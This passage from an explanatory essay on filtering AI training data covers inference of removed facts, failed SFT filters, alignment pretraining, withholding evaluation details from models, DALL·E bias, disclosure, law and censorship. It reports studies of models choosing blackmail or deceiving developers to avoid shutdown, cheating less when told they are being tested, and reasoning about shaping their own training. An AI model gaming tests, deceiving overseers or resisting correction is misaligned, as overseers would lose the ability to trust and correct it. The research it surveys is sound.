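O'Brien and colleagues also have a reply to the worry about search tools. Someone who can find the right passage with such a tool could read it without the model's help, so the model adds little. This is convincing when one passage contains the whole answer, which is the only case their test covers. It is less convincing when the answer is scattered over many sources. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a procedure depends on 30 details from different papers, and that a novice gets each of them right 90% of the time. The chance of getting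 all of them right is

$$0.9^{30} \approx 4\%$$

If a model's help raises the chance of success on each of the 30 details to 99%, the chance of success on all of them becomes $0.99^{30} \approx 74\%$. This help makes a large difference even though every paper was already public. A model gives this kind of help when it searches the web, reads dozens of pages and reasons about which to believe.

Filtering might still make such a model less useful to an attacker. In the open-book test, the researchers had picked the right abstract for the model. A model that has to search on its own must choose search terms and judge which of two conflicting papers is more reliable, and one that was never trained on the field may do both badly. To find out, researchers would have to give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same search tool and a task that requires many sources.

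### Working it out from the rest

The hospital in an earlier section could delete its smoking column and still estimate who smokes from blood pressure and postcode. Similarly, a corpus can imply a fact that no document in it states. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether language models infer such facts during training, without being able to write out their reasoning.

In their best-known test, they gave five real cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and direction from each one to cities identified by their real names. If City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney, it lies somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second distance usually narrows this down to two points, and a third picks one of them, so a few statements together imply that the city is Paris, although no single statement does. The researchers used only named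 cities at least 2,000 km away so that the model couldn't just copy a close neighbor. They also added noise to the distances.

After about 5,000 statements per city, the models predicted new distances with an average error of 283 km. More importantly, they could answer questions unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, such as which country City 50337 is in or what people eat there. They made many mistakes, but they consistently did better than a baseline that controls for lucky guesses. The researchers calculated this baseline by asking the same question about the other invented names and counting how often the model still answered "Paris".

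Four other tasks gave similar results. In one, the models trained on single flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and could then report that the coin was biased. One flip reveals almost nothing about the bias, and even after 100 flips the share of heads is typically off by about 5 percentage points, so the models must have combined many examples. In another task, the models trained on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, such as 19 and 6, and could then write its definition (divide by three and round down) and work out an input from an output.

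GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of training it on them. This suggests that the models drew their conclusions during training, rather than recalling the examples and solving the puzzle when asked. If so, a developer who reads everything a model writes would never see the step where it worked out a forbidden fact.

The method was unreliable, though. The models could not work out some functions at all, and smaller models struggled with complicated patterns. The tests were also easier in some ways than reconstructing a removed protocol. The models already knew about Paris and division, so they only had to recognize which one fitted the evidence, whereas a model trained on filtered data would have to work out something it had never encountered. The city test also supplied thousands of statements that all used the same label, whereas hints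 about a laboratory method would come from documents that use different terms and mostly discuss something else.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored not much above guessing on the answer-only version of WMDP-Bio, even though their training data still included plenty of ordinary biology. This offers some reassurance that models can't easily deduce what was removed from what remains. But many of those questions ask for particular findings, such as which mutations appeared in a certain experiment, and nobody can deduce those from a textbook. The next step in a standard laboratory procedure may be much easier to deduce.

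More capable models may also infer more. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where Treutlein and colleagues compared them. Models may combine material from different stages of training. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines how models use facts from earlier training data to make sense of later examples, so a filter applied to one stage may leave a hint in another. Models that reason at length could also derive facts when someone asks for them. The filtering experiments don't show how far they would get, because O'Brien and colleagues never trained their models to reason this way. A direct test would be to ask a strong reasoning model trained on a filtered corpus to derive what the filter had removed.

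### Why deleting bad examples often fails

Developers also filter data to influence how a model behaves. Here the results are worse. In 2025, two research teams, Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues, pretrained models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on data without toxic or otherwise harmful text, then trained them to behave safely. According to O'Brien and colleagues, both teams found that these models were sometimes easier to trick with adversarial prompts than models that had read the harmful text. Both suspected that a model has to understand harmful behavior to avoid it. (The models trained without medical tokens, which learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, suggest that this isn't always so.)

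O'Brien and colleagues reconcile this with their own success by distinguishing knowledge from tendencies. A tendency, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, doesn't depend on precise facts from a few documents. They therefore hypothesize that filtering will work against unwanted knowledge but fail against unwanted tendencies.

Leaving out data on a subject may not prevent a related tendency, because the tendency can come from data on another subject. In OpenAI's *Emergent misalignment*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Filtering out text about crime would not have removed the car advice.

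The most informative test comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team had found that most safety-relevant traits in Gemini models seem to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates example answers. A June 2026 follow-up, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, investigates why an obvious remedy, removing the examples that show a bad trait, works so poorly.

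One of the traits was date confusion. When asked to summarize a document from 2026, Gemini sometimes doubts that it is really 2026. Another was blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. The researchers took a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining and fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an openly documented model. Both traits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers to those prompts, but not when the researchers used the answers that came with the Olmo data, which other models had written.

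The researchers then looked for the examples responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 examples, one of the two answers mentioned a date. The table shows the results of treating these 734 prompts differently from the rest.

| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Present |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini | Almost unchanged |
| Olmo data | Gemini | Absent |
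| Gemini | Olmo data | Present |

The date prompts were enough to cause the trait, and replacing their answers was enough to remove it, but deleting the prompts did almost nothing. Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 role-playing prompts, and it was easier to cause. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts, selected because one of the models had refused to answer them, also increased blackmail.

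A plausible explanation is that a model always has to respond somehow. A model that has never learned a virology protocol can't produce one, but a model with no examples of how to talk about dates can still talk about them, and it falls back on whatever fits the rest of its training. That training includes the remaining answers, which all came from a model that tended to treat the date as doubtful and may contain subtle signs of that doubt. On this explanation, replacing the bad answers works better than removing them because it shows the model what to do instead.

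The researchers don't know exactly how the trait gets through. They consider seven hypotheses, including that the filter misses milder examples and that the model infers what sort of character would have written the answers. Another is subliminal learning, which Anthropic demonstrated when a model picked up traits from another model's answers even though neither AI classifiers nor people who read many of the answers could reliably find any sign of them. Subliminal learning probably doesn't explain these results, because it fails when the two models have different starting points, as Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro do.

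The failure extends beyond dates and blackmail. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) cites work by Conmy in which models also acquired negative emotion and political censorship from other models' answers. These traits could pass on even after the researchers had removed the documents that obviously showed them. But for negative emotion, the Google DeepMind team found that changing the prompts mattered more than changing which model wrote the answers, so a remedy for one trait may not work for another.

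### What models read about AI

Many texts on the web describe AI systems that lie, seize power or resist being switched off. A model might learn from them that AIs behave this way. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI.

The researchers trained four models. The first used ordinary data. The second used the same data after they removed most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans, which together made up 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two used the ordinary data plus about 1% of artificial documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

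The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving a developer to avoid being shut down. They wrote the artificial documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios and used the rest to test whether any effect would carry over. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action.

| Pretraining data | Matching scenarios | Held-back scenarios |
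|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behavior added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering did reduce a tendency here, which counts against a strict version of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis. But adding good examples worked much better, and it worked about as well whether or not the bad examples had been filtered out. This fits the date experiment, where the model also needed something to imitate.

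Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model's training data rarely described an AI in a high-stakes situation, so the model probably hadn't learned many of the considerations involved. Their examples of good behavior often show an AI that considers the harmful option and then rejects it. A thorough filter for misbehavior might well delete such stories because they describe the misbehavior.

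The model that had read good examples kept its advantage through further training. Tice and colleagues trained all the models on the same conversations and preferences to turn them into assistants, and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The ordinary model then chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model that had read good examples chose it 9% of the time. Oddly, the model that had read extra examples of bad behavior also did better than the ordinary one. This agrees with Li and colleagues' idea that early exposure to bad behavior makes it easier to train away later.

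The first and third rows of the table are hard to interpret. With two options, a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned one half the time, so scores of 45% and 51% could partly reflect random choice. The experiment also measures only which of two described actions a fairly weak model selects, not what a capable model would do in a long task with real tools. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run for each version. The good examples also did not prevent the kind of spillover seen with the car advice.

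Adding the good examples also slightly lowered the average score on seven general tests, from 49% to between 45% and 47%, depending on when the researchers added them. The filtered model averaged 48%. Adding the examples only near the end of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a developer could apply the method to an existing model.

Removing documents makes sense as a way to keep a model ignorant of a technique. To keep a model from behaving badly, however, the experiments mostly support adding or rewriting data rather than minimizing it.

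### Withholding details of training and tests

Knowledge about a model's own training is somewhere between the two, because the facts may be harmless but could help a model that already has a bad tendency. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them* (2026), Cam Tice proposes that developers filter descriptions of specific training environments, evaluations and oversight methods out of the pretraining data of potentially dangerous models. A model that knows how a test works may be able to behave well only while taking it. Tice argues that without that knowledge, gaming the tests would be less useful, and developers would keep more of their ability to catch a misaligned model, at least for a while.

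Tice acknowledges that this rests largely on intuition and conceptual argument, and wants more experiments before making formal recommendations. The available measurements support the concern but do not test the remedy. Højmark and Newman (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its actions might influence its later training. They had not tried to provoke this, and the test environments did not mention training. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers shared, but a model with worse goals could use the same reasoning to preserve them.

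Tentative evidence also suggests that a model can behave better because it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence barely changed its predecessor's rate, which fell from 57% to 53%. These figures come from one task and a couple of days' work. They also show a limit of filtering pretraining data, which could not have kept the model from learning about the test because that information was in the prompt.

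A model may also infer from a scenario's artificial look that it is being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a researcher describes filtering the examples for one stage of training to remove every transcript in which a model showed awareness of being tested. The awareness still increased over the rest of the training. This resembles the failure with date confusion and suggests that a general suspicion of being tested is more like a tendency than a learned fact.

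If O'Brien and colleagues' distinction holds, filtering is more likely to work against precise details, such as how a particular test computes its score or what a monitoring system looks for. Despite their results with good examples, Tice and colleagues also think filtering may remain important for such details. They mention detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help the model work out when someone is reading that reasoning.

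The idea dates back to at least 2023, when *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* proposed a broader filter. Its LessWrong version, *The case for removing alignment and ML research*, describes dropping whole discussion forums and all machine learning papers as a crude first option. However, many developers hope to use AI models for safety research, and a model that has never read any would be a poor assistant. To address this, the essay proposes training the model without the material, testing whether it is safe, and only then fine-tuning it on safety research. The relearning experiments suggest that such fine-tuning could take little effort. But the resulting assistant would know about the tests, so developers could not rely on its ignorance if they tested it again.

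Leaving data out doesn't help if the model can look up its own tests on the web. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that researchers who think of a new way for AI to cause harm describe it privately to the people who can act on it, instead of publishing it where it could end up in training data. This would also limit what a model could find online. The post gives some reasons to be less worried, including that Hu and colleagues needed "mountains of data" to produce their largest effects. Unlike filtering, secrecy would make it harder for researchers outside the leading organizations to work on the risks those organizations take most seriously.

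## What developers do, what the law asks and what is disputed

Developers have filtered the training data of released models for years. OpenAI published one of the fullest accounts of the results in 2022, when it described how it had kept violent and sexual images out of the training data for DALL·E 2, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. The filter made the model less likely to produce such images, but it also changed which people the model depicted.

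### Fewer women in the pictures

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images. For each kind of image it wanted to exclude, it wrote a specification, collected a few hundred examples and counterexamples, and trained a classifier. It then improved the classifier by having people label the images most likely to be misclassified. The company set strict thresholds because it could train the model on more data later, but would find it much harder to remove what the model had already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

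To test the filters, the company trained one version of GLIDE, an earlier image model, on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. The filtered version produced less explicit content. But when the prompt was "a ceo", the unfiltered version drew more men than women, and the filtered version drew almost only men. OpenAI suggests this may be because the original images showed women in sexualized contexts more often, or because the classifiers were biased. Either would make the filters delete more pictures of women.

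The captions supported this. Filtering made the word "woman" 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent, so "woman" became about 8.5% less frequent relative to "man". That change seems too small to turn a mixed group of chief executives into a nearly all-male one. Perhaps the filters affected some kinds of pictures much more than others, or the model amplified the imbalance.

The company corrected the problem by giving the remaining images different weights in training. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, then weighted each image $x$ by

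$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

OpenAI's example is a dataset of half cats and half dogs, from which a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Dogs are then only a third of what remains. If the classifier sees equal numbers of images from both datasets, a picture of a dog comes from the unfiltered one with probability

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/3} = 0.6$$

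which gives it a weight of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The same calculation gives a cat a weight of 0.75. Each dog now counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the original balance.

This reweighting only works if the classifier is fairly weak. Filtering raises the share of every remaining image by the same factor, so a classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give them all the same weight and correct nothing. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that recognized broad categories. With the new weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values. But reweighting can't replace the variety in the deleted pictures of women, because it only makes the model learn more from the ones that are left.

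The same account describes a much larger deletion that did no obvious harm. Predecessors of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training images, mostly simple graphics with many near-copies in the dataset. A search using 50,000 prompts from the training data found a few hundred such cases. The company then deleted near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the dataset. People who compared the results slightly preferred the model trained on the smaller dataset, and it reproduced no training images when the company repeated the search. This was data minimization in its ordinary sense, since it removed redundant data. The smaller cut of 5% had distorted the model, so the size of a deletion is a poor guide to its side effects.

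For its next image model, the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this left more training data and reduced the bias against depicting women. In an early trial, the people in the model's pictures were mostly white, young and female. The imbalance between men and women had apparently reversed, though the filter change may not be the reason.

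The early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce sexual content. Users could also get around blocked words by using other descriptions, such as "red liquid" instead of "blood". Filtering the training data could not have prevented this, because the model needs to know how to draw red liquid for pictures of wine and paint. OpenAI therefore also checked prompts and finished images.

### What developers disclose

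Lists of AI safeguards now commonly include data filtering. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026), a survey by the AI governance research organization GovAI, covers five practices: data filtering, post-training techniques, monitoring, access control and evaluations before release. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists filtering among common ways to limit what models know or can do. Maiwald and colleagues call filtering one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models.

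Of the organizations that released a major model in 2025, Casper and colleagues selected the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They then read the documentation of each organization's most downloaded model. The table shows how much each organization reported there about choosing training data for safety.

| Length of the description | Models |
|---|---|
| A dedicated section | Granite 3.3 (IBM) |
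| A paragraph | gpt-oss (OpenAI), Nemotron Nano (NVIDIA), Phi-4 (Microsoft) |
| One to three sentences | Qwen3 (Alibaba), Gemma 3 (Google) |
| No mention | DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE Deep (LG), LLaDA-8B, GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) |

Six out of ten is more than for any other safeguard in the comparison. None of the documents mentions training a model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI reported fine-tuning its model adversarially before release to see what an attacker could get out of it. But some of the six descriptions concern later stages of training, so fewer than six developers report filtering their pretraining data. Others may filter it without reporting it. The researchers also looked at image and video models that other studies had linked to deepfakes. Of the six in their table, only two have documentation that mentions choosing data for safety, in no more than three sentences.

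Closed models are not necessarily better documented. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more than 70 pages long. It covers data and training in less than two pages, and how well people can monitor the model in 28.

The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety", which could cover anything from removing spam to removing virology. Developers report the amount of text as one of three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. GPT-6 Astra falls in the highest range.

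Developers are more specific about material that is illegal to possess. OpenAI (2025) states that it avoids and filters out child sexual abuse material. There is no dispute about dual use here, because no legitimate user needs the capability.

Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much computing power this took, which makes it hard to explain why filtering worked in one model and not in another. A reader would also need to know the forget domain, the detection method, the share of harmful text the filter missed, and the filter's effect on the finished model. Measuring that effect costs the most because the developer must train a second model without the filter. Companies are unlikely to repeat their largest training runs for this purpose, but they could report results for a pair of smaller models, as OpenAI did with GLIDE.

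Developers have good reason not to publish a precise list of what a filter removes, because it would help an attacker collect the same material. For a similar reason, O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had removed. But this doesn't explain why developers leave out the total amount removed or their test results.

Outsiders also have to take the developer's word for any of this. A developer could in principle use cryptography to prove that it had excluded certain data without revealing the rest of the corpus, but according to Casper and colleagues, such proofs require too much computation to be practical for models with billions of parameters and trillions of training examples.

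### Whether to filter frontier models

The most informative public statement about filtering at a leading company is a short post, without figures, by Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic. Wei explains why the company looked into filtering out knowledge of chemical and biological weapons and decided that it wasn't the right approach. Wei accepts that limiting a model's knowledge of the subject would be an appealing safeguard, because nobody could then get that knowledge out by tricking the model or stealing its weights.

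But removing only the text directly about these weapons had relatively little effect on what the models could do. Removing more had mixed results. Wei thinks better results would probably have required removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would have made the models much less useful to scientists. Wei also expects filtering to matter less as models increasingly use tools to do their own research. Anthropic instead relies on Constitutional Classifiers, separate systems that screen conversations for dangerous content. The company can update these when a new attack appears, without retraining the model.

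Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had reported in 2025 that filtering reduced harmful capabilities by 33% and preserved useful ones. That 33% was a drop of only 2.9 percentage points, which someone could fairly call relatively small, so what looks like a reversal may be a difference more in presentation than in fact.

Kyle O'Brien, who led the experiment that filtered biology out of 6.9-billion-parameter models, replied that people should see more evidence before changing their minds in either direction. O'Brien wanted to know:

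- how much dangerous capability the filter removed, compared with how much neighboring knowledge was lost
- whether Anthropic used a simple list of blocked terms or a filter with several stages
- whether it replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, or tried to repair the damage by fine-tuning on safe data
- whether the tests resembled textbook questions or longer practical tasks designed by experts
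- whether Anthropic had run these experiments at all, or had extrapolated from simpler ones

In O'Brien's experience, replacing the filtered data with extra general biology text prevents most of the damage to harmless knowledge. If Anthropic did not try this, its filter may have looked more harmful to science than it had to be.

Experiments of this kind would not be expensive for a large company. At $4–5 per chip-hour, training one of the models that O'Brien and colleagues used would cost roughly $63,000–78,000. But the dispute is over whether the results hold for a frontier model, and experiments on a model of that size can't settle it. O'Brien reports that the researchers haven't been able to study how filtering changes with scale because they lack the computing power.

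Another argument in the same discussion doesn't depend on experimental results. Suppose a filter kept all dangerous knowledge out of a model without removing any other knowledge. The model could still find dangerous information on the web and reason about it. To prevent that, the developer would have to monitor the model or train it not to help. But if those methods work, the developer doesn't need the filter.

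This would be convincing only if the other methods never failed, because a filter can reduce the harm when they do. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the company's classifiers for biological weapons had been inactive for 11 months on exchanges with contractors. This doesn't mean that anyone misused the model. But a safeguard that runs alongside a model can be off without anyone noticing, whereas the effect of filtering the data before training stays in every copy of the model until someone retrains it. It is unclear how much a filter would help in such a case, since Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of how well a large model can research a subject it never learned.

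Two reports on more capable models are less encouraging. One participant in the discussion wrote that Anthropic had filtered some of this material from the data for Claude Opus 4, hoping to keep the model below the capability level at which its policy requires stricter safeguards, but could not conclusively show that it had succeeded. Casper and colleagues cite a finding by Wallace and colleagues that the filtering used for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. They suspect that success depends on the details of the filter, but nobody can check this without those details.

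*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is more optimistic, and refers to emerging research showing that developers can build strong safeguards into a model by changing its pretraining data. In its discussion of safer datasets, it cites the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues and by Tice and colleagues. Both used models with 6.9 billion parameters, so the paper adds little evidence about frontier models.

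Both sides also have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic sells access to its models, including to scientists, and developed the classifiers it prefers. O'Brien researches filtering. Still, their positions overlap in part. Wei would not rule out filtering for subjects with little beneficial use, or for papers about how developers control untrustworthy models. O'Brien regards the tradeoff as debatable only for closed models, because users of an open-weight model can remove its other safeguards.

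O'Brien also suggests a compromise for closed models. A company could pretrain one model on filtered data and offer it to more than 99% of its users. It could then train a copy on the removed material and give registered biologists access to that copy. Easy relearning would be an advantage here because the developer could make the second version cheaply. Whether the compromise would satisfy Wei depends on how many people need the removed knowledge. It works well if only a few thousand virologists need it, but less well if every student and doctor who asks about infectious disease does.

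### What the law requires

Data protection law doesn't settle these questions, because most dangerous knowledge isn't personal data. The dispute over how strictly to apply the law to AI isn't about dangerous knowledge, but it affects how much text developers can collect.

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Reconciling AI with the Data Minimization Principle* (2025) argues for a flexible reading of the principle. The Centre is part of the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, which funds it along with corporate members, so it is close to the companies that the rule restrains. Like CNIL, the French data protection authority, it holds that the law allows very large datasets if the purpose requires them, but that even a single unneeded item can be excessive. It adds that developers can't always tell at the start which data will be useful, particularly in pretraining, and that a narrow reading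 could hold back innovation.

Regulators partly agree. In a paper the Centre cites, the data protection authorities of the German states of Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein reject the idea that minimization simply means using less data. They consider large datasets essential where a developer needs them to prevent biased results. The AI Act also requires representative datasets for high-risk systems. Removing data can make a model's output less balanced, as happened when images were removed from DALL·E 2's training data.

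But regulators do enforce limits. In another of the Centre's examples, a pharmaceutical company wanted the records of every active patient at the medical centers taking part in a prostate cancer study. Most of those patients did not have the disease, so their records were clearly unnecessary for such a narrow purpose, and CNIL refused the request.

To decide what is necessary, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership recommends a test in five steps:

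1. Define the purpose and how to measure success.
2. Consider less intrusive alternatives, such as fewer features or artificial data.
3. Show that the chosen amount of data is necessary, including whether the benefit of adding more levels off.
4. Keep the data only as long as the purpose requires.
5. Make someone responsible for the decision and review it regularly.

The third step resembles the stopping rule that Shanmugam and colleagues built for recommender systems. A developer that applied it honestly might have to collect less. But the Centre also says the principle permits additional data when the benefit outweighs the risk to the people concerned. This standard is much looser than necessity, which the same paper says covers only data that is "essential, not merely useful". Nearly any data that improves a popular model could pass the looser test.

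Biega and Finck, academics at a Max Planck Institute and the University of Tübingen, argue that data minimization should be taken more seriously. They are replying to industry groups and some scholars who had argued that the principle was unworkable in an age of big data, or that Europe was harming itself by keeping it. They say many systems could work with much less data than they use, because additional data brings diminishing returns. They also point out that Google had started deleting new users' web activity after 3 or 18 months by default, which suggests that a large company can manage without old data.

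In their view, the real obstacles are that engineers lack concrete guidance on how to measure compliance, using less data can conflict with fairness, removing someone's data from a trained model is expensive, and authorities don't enforce the law enough. They see these as reasons to improve the rule rather than abandon it. However, their 2021 paper is about profiling, personalization and automated decisions, where the purpose is fairly specific. It doesn't show that a large language model could be trained adequately on much less text.

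Many US state privacy laws limit a company to the data it needs for the purposes it has disclosed, so it can permit itself more data by disclosing more purposes. Maryland has a stricter rule, which limits the company to the data it needs for the specific product or service the consumer requested. Under that standard, a company would probably struggle to justify training a general-purpose model on the messages of someone who had only asked for help with an invoice. According to the Centre, Congress and other states have considered this standard but have so far rejected it. The standard would protect the customer but wouldn't affect what the model learns about viruses from published papers.

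The AI Act comes closer to regulating capabilities. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which depend partly on what a model can do. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Its examples of safety measures include filtering training data, monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, and giving people access in stages. A developer can therefore choose to rely on classifiers, as Anthropic does, and not filter the training data.

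### Controlling pathogen data at the source

Neither filtering nor data protection law stops an attacker from getting the removed data. In 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed controlling access to dangerous pathogen data at the source. This would address two weaknesses of filtering, because attackers would not have the data to fine-tune a model, and a model with a search tool would not find it on the web.

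The proposal makes most sense for data that isn't public yet. Many people already have copies of the viral sequences in public databases, so restricting those now would achieve little. New laboratory measurements are a better target, especially ones that link particular mutations to how easily a virus spreads or evades immunity. An attacker would find these much harder to replace than a sequence. Controlling the viral data might not be enough, though, since the filtered protein models regained some skill with viral mutations without that data.

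When a developer filters its corpus, the disadvantages fall on that model's users, whereas restricting access to a database affects every researcher who needs the data, including those who never use AI. They have to apply, wait and perhaps work on a secure computer. Other scientists would find it harder to check published results. Researchers at small institutions or in poorer countries might struggle to meet the conditions, even if they work where an outbreak is most likely to start. Delays would be most harmful during an outbreak, when laboratories need to share data within days.

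The burden of these controls depends on how much data they cover. A rule for a few kinds of measurement on a few dangerous viruses might affect only a small number of laboratories, while one for all data on viruses that infect humans would obstruct much of vaccine research. The controls have to work everywhere the data is kept, because one leak could make a dataset permanently public.

### The same tools in a censor's hands

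Developers can use the same kind of filter to keep a model from learning virology or from learning about a historical massacre. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI safety methods are dual-use, and that researchers are unintentionally building better tools for censorship and manipulation. They regard a use as clear misuse if it violates internationally recognized human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge what was done.

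Developers can limit a model's unwanted capabilities with three kinds of control. Filtering pretraining data has the most fundamental effects, but it requires the most computing power and expertise, as well as access to the whole training process. Post-training takes fewer resources, but users may be able to undo or circumvent it. Controls on a running model, such as hidden instructions or a classifier that blocks answers, take the fewest resources and are the most superficial.

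Their main evidence that filtering is already used for censorship comes from China. They cite press reports that Chinese AI companies begin by removing problematic material from their data and compiling lists of forbidden keywords, including terms related to subverting state power. The Communist Party's official newspaper has also produced a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. O'Brien and colleagues used a similar keyword method, but their terms came from scientific papers.

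Censorship can also spread without anyone filtering a model's data on purpose, because even a developer that collects everything it can find misses text that others have removed. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models censored their answers when users wrote in Simplified Chinese. They attribute this to the available text, which the Chinese government had already shaped.

The best reply is that a government doesn't need filtering research to censor AI. It can ban foreign models, as China has done, or order companies to block certain answers. Ball and Hackemann discuss this reply, and their comparison supports it, because the controls that take the fewest resources are the easiest to change when the official line changes. Companies were filtering text by keyword long before anyone used the method against biological weapons. Stopping safety research would therefore take little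 away from censors. Ball and Hackemann don't want it to stop, since models without safeguards can help criminals and harm vulnerable users.

The reply is weaker for the newer methods. Blocking an answer leaves evidence, and people can sometimes trick the model into giving the answer anyway, whereas a model that never learned about an event gives no sign that anything is missing. Removing a few historical facts while preserving everything else is the same technical problem as removing a few dangerous protocols, so researchers who make filters more precise, or removed knowledge harder to restore, are also improving the features that a censor would value most.

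For now, filtering is not very durable, which helps people who want to undo censorship. If a model's weights are open, they can fine-tune it on the missing history, which is easy to find outside the country that suppressed it, or paste an article into the prompt. Users of a closed model can only paste in an article, and this works only if they know that something is missing and no other control blocks the answer.

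Ball and Hackemann recommend that developers disclose their data and methods, at least to independent auditors, and that researchers build tests that detect suppressed information without a developer's cooperation. They also want enough competing models that users can compare answers. Disclosure would help with safety too, because an auditor who knew which subjects a developer had removed, and how much text on each, could check whether the filter covered dangerous biology and whether it covered anything else.
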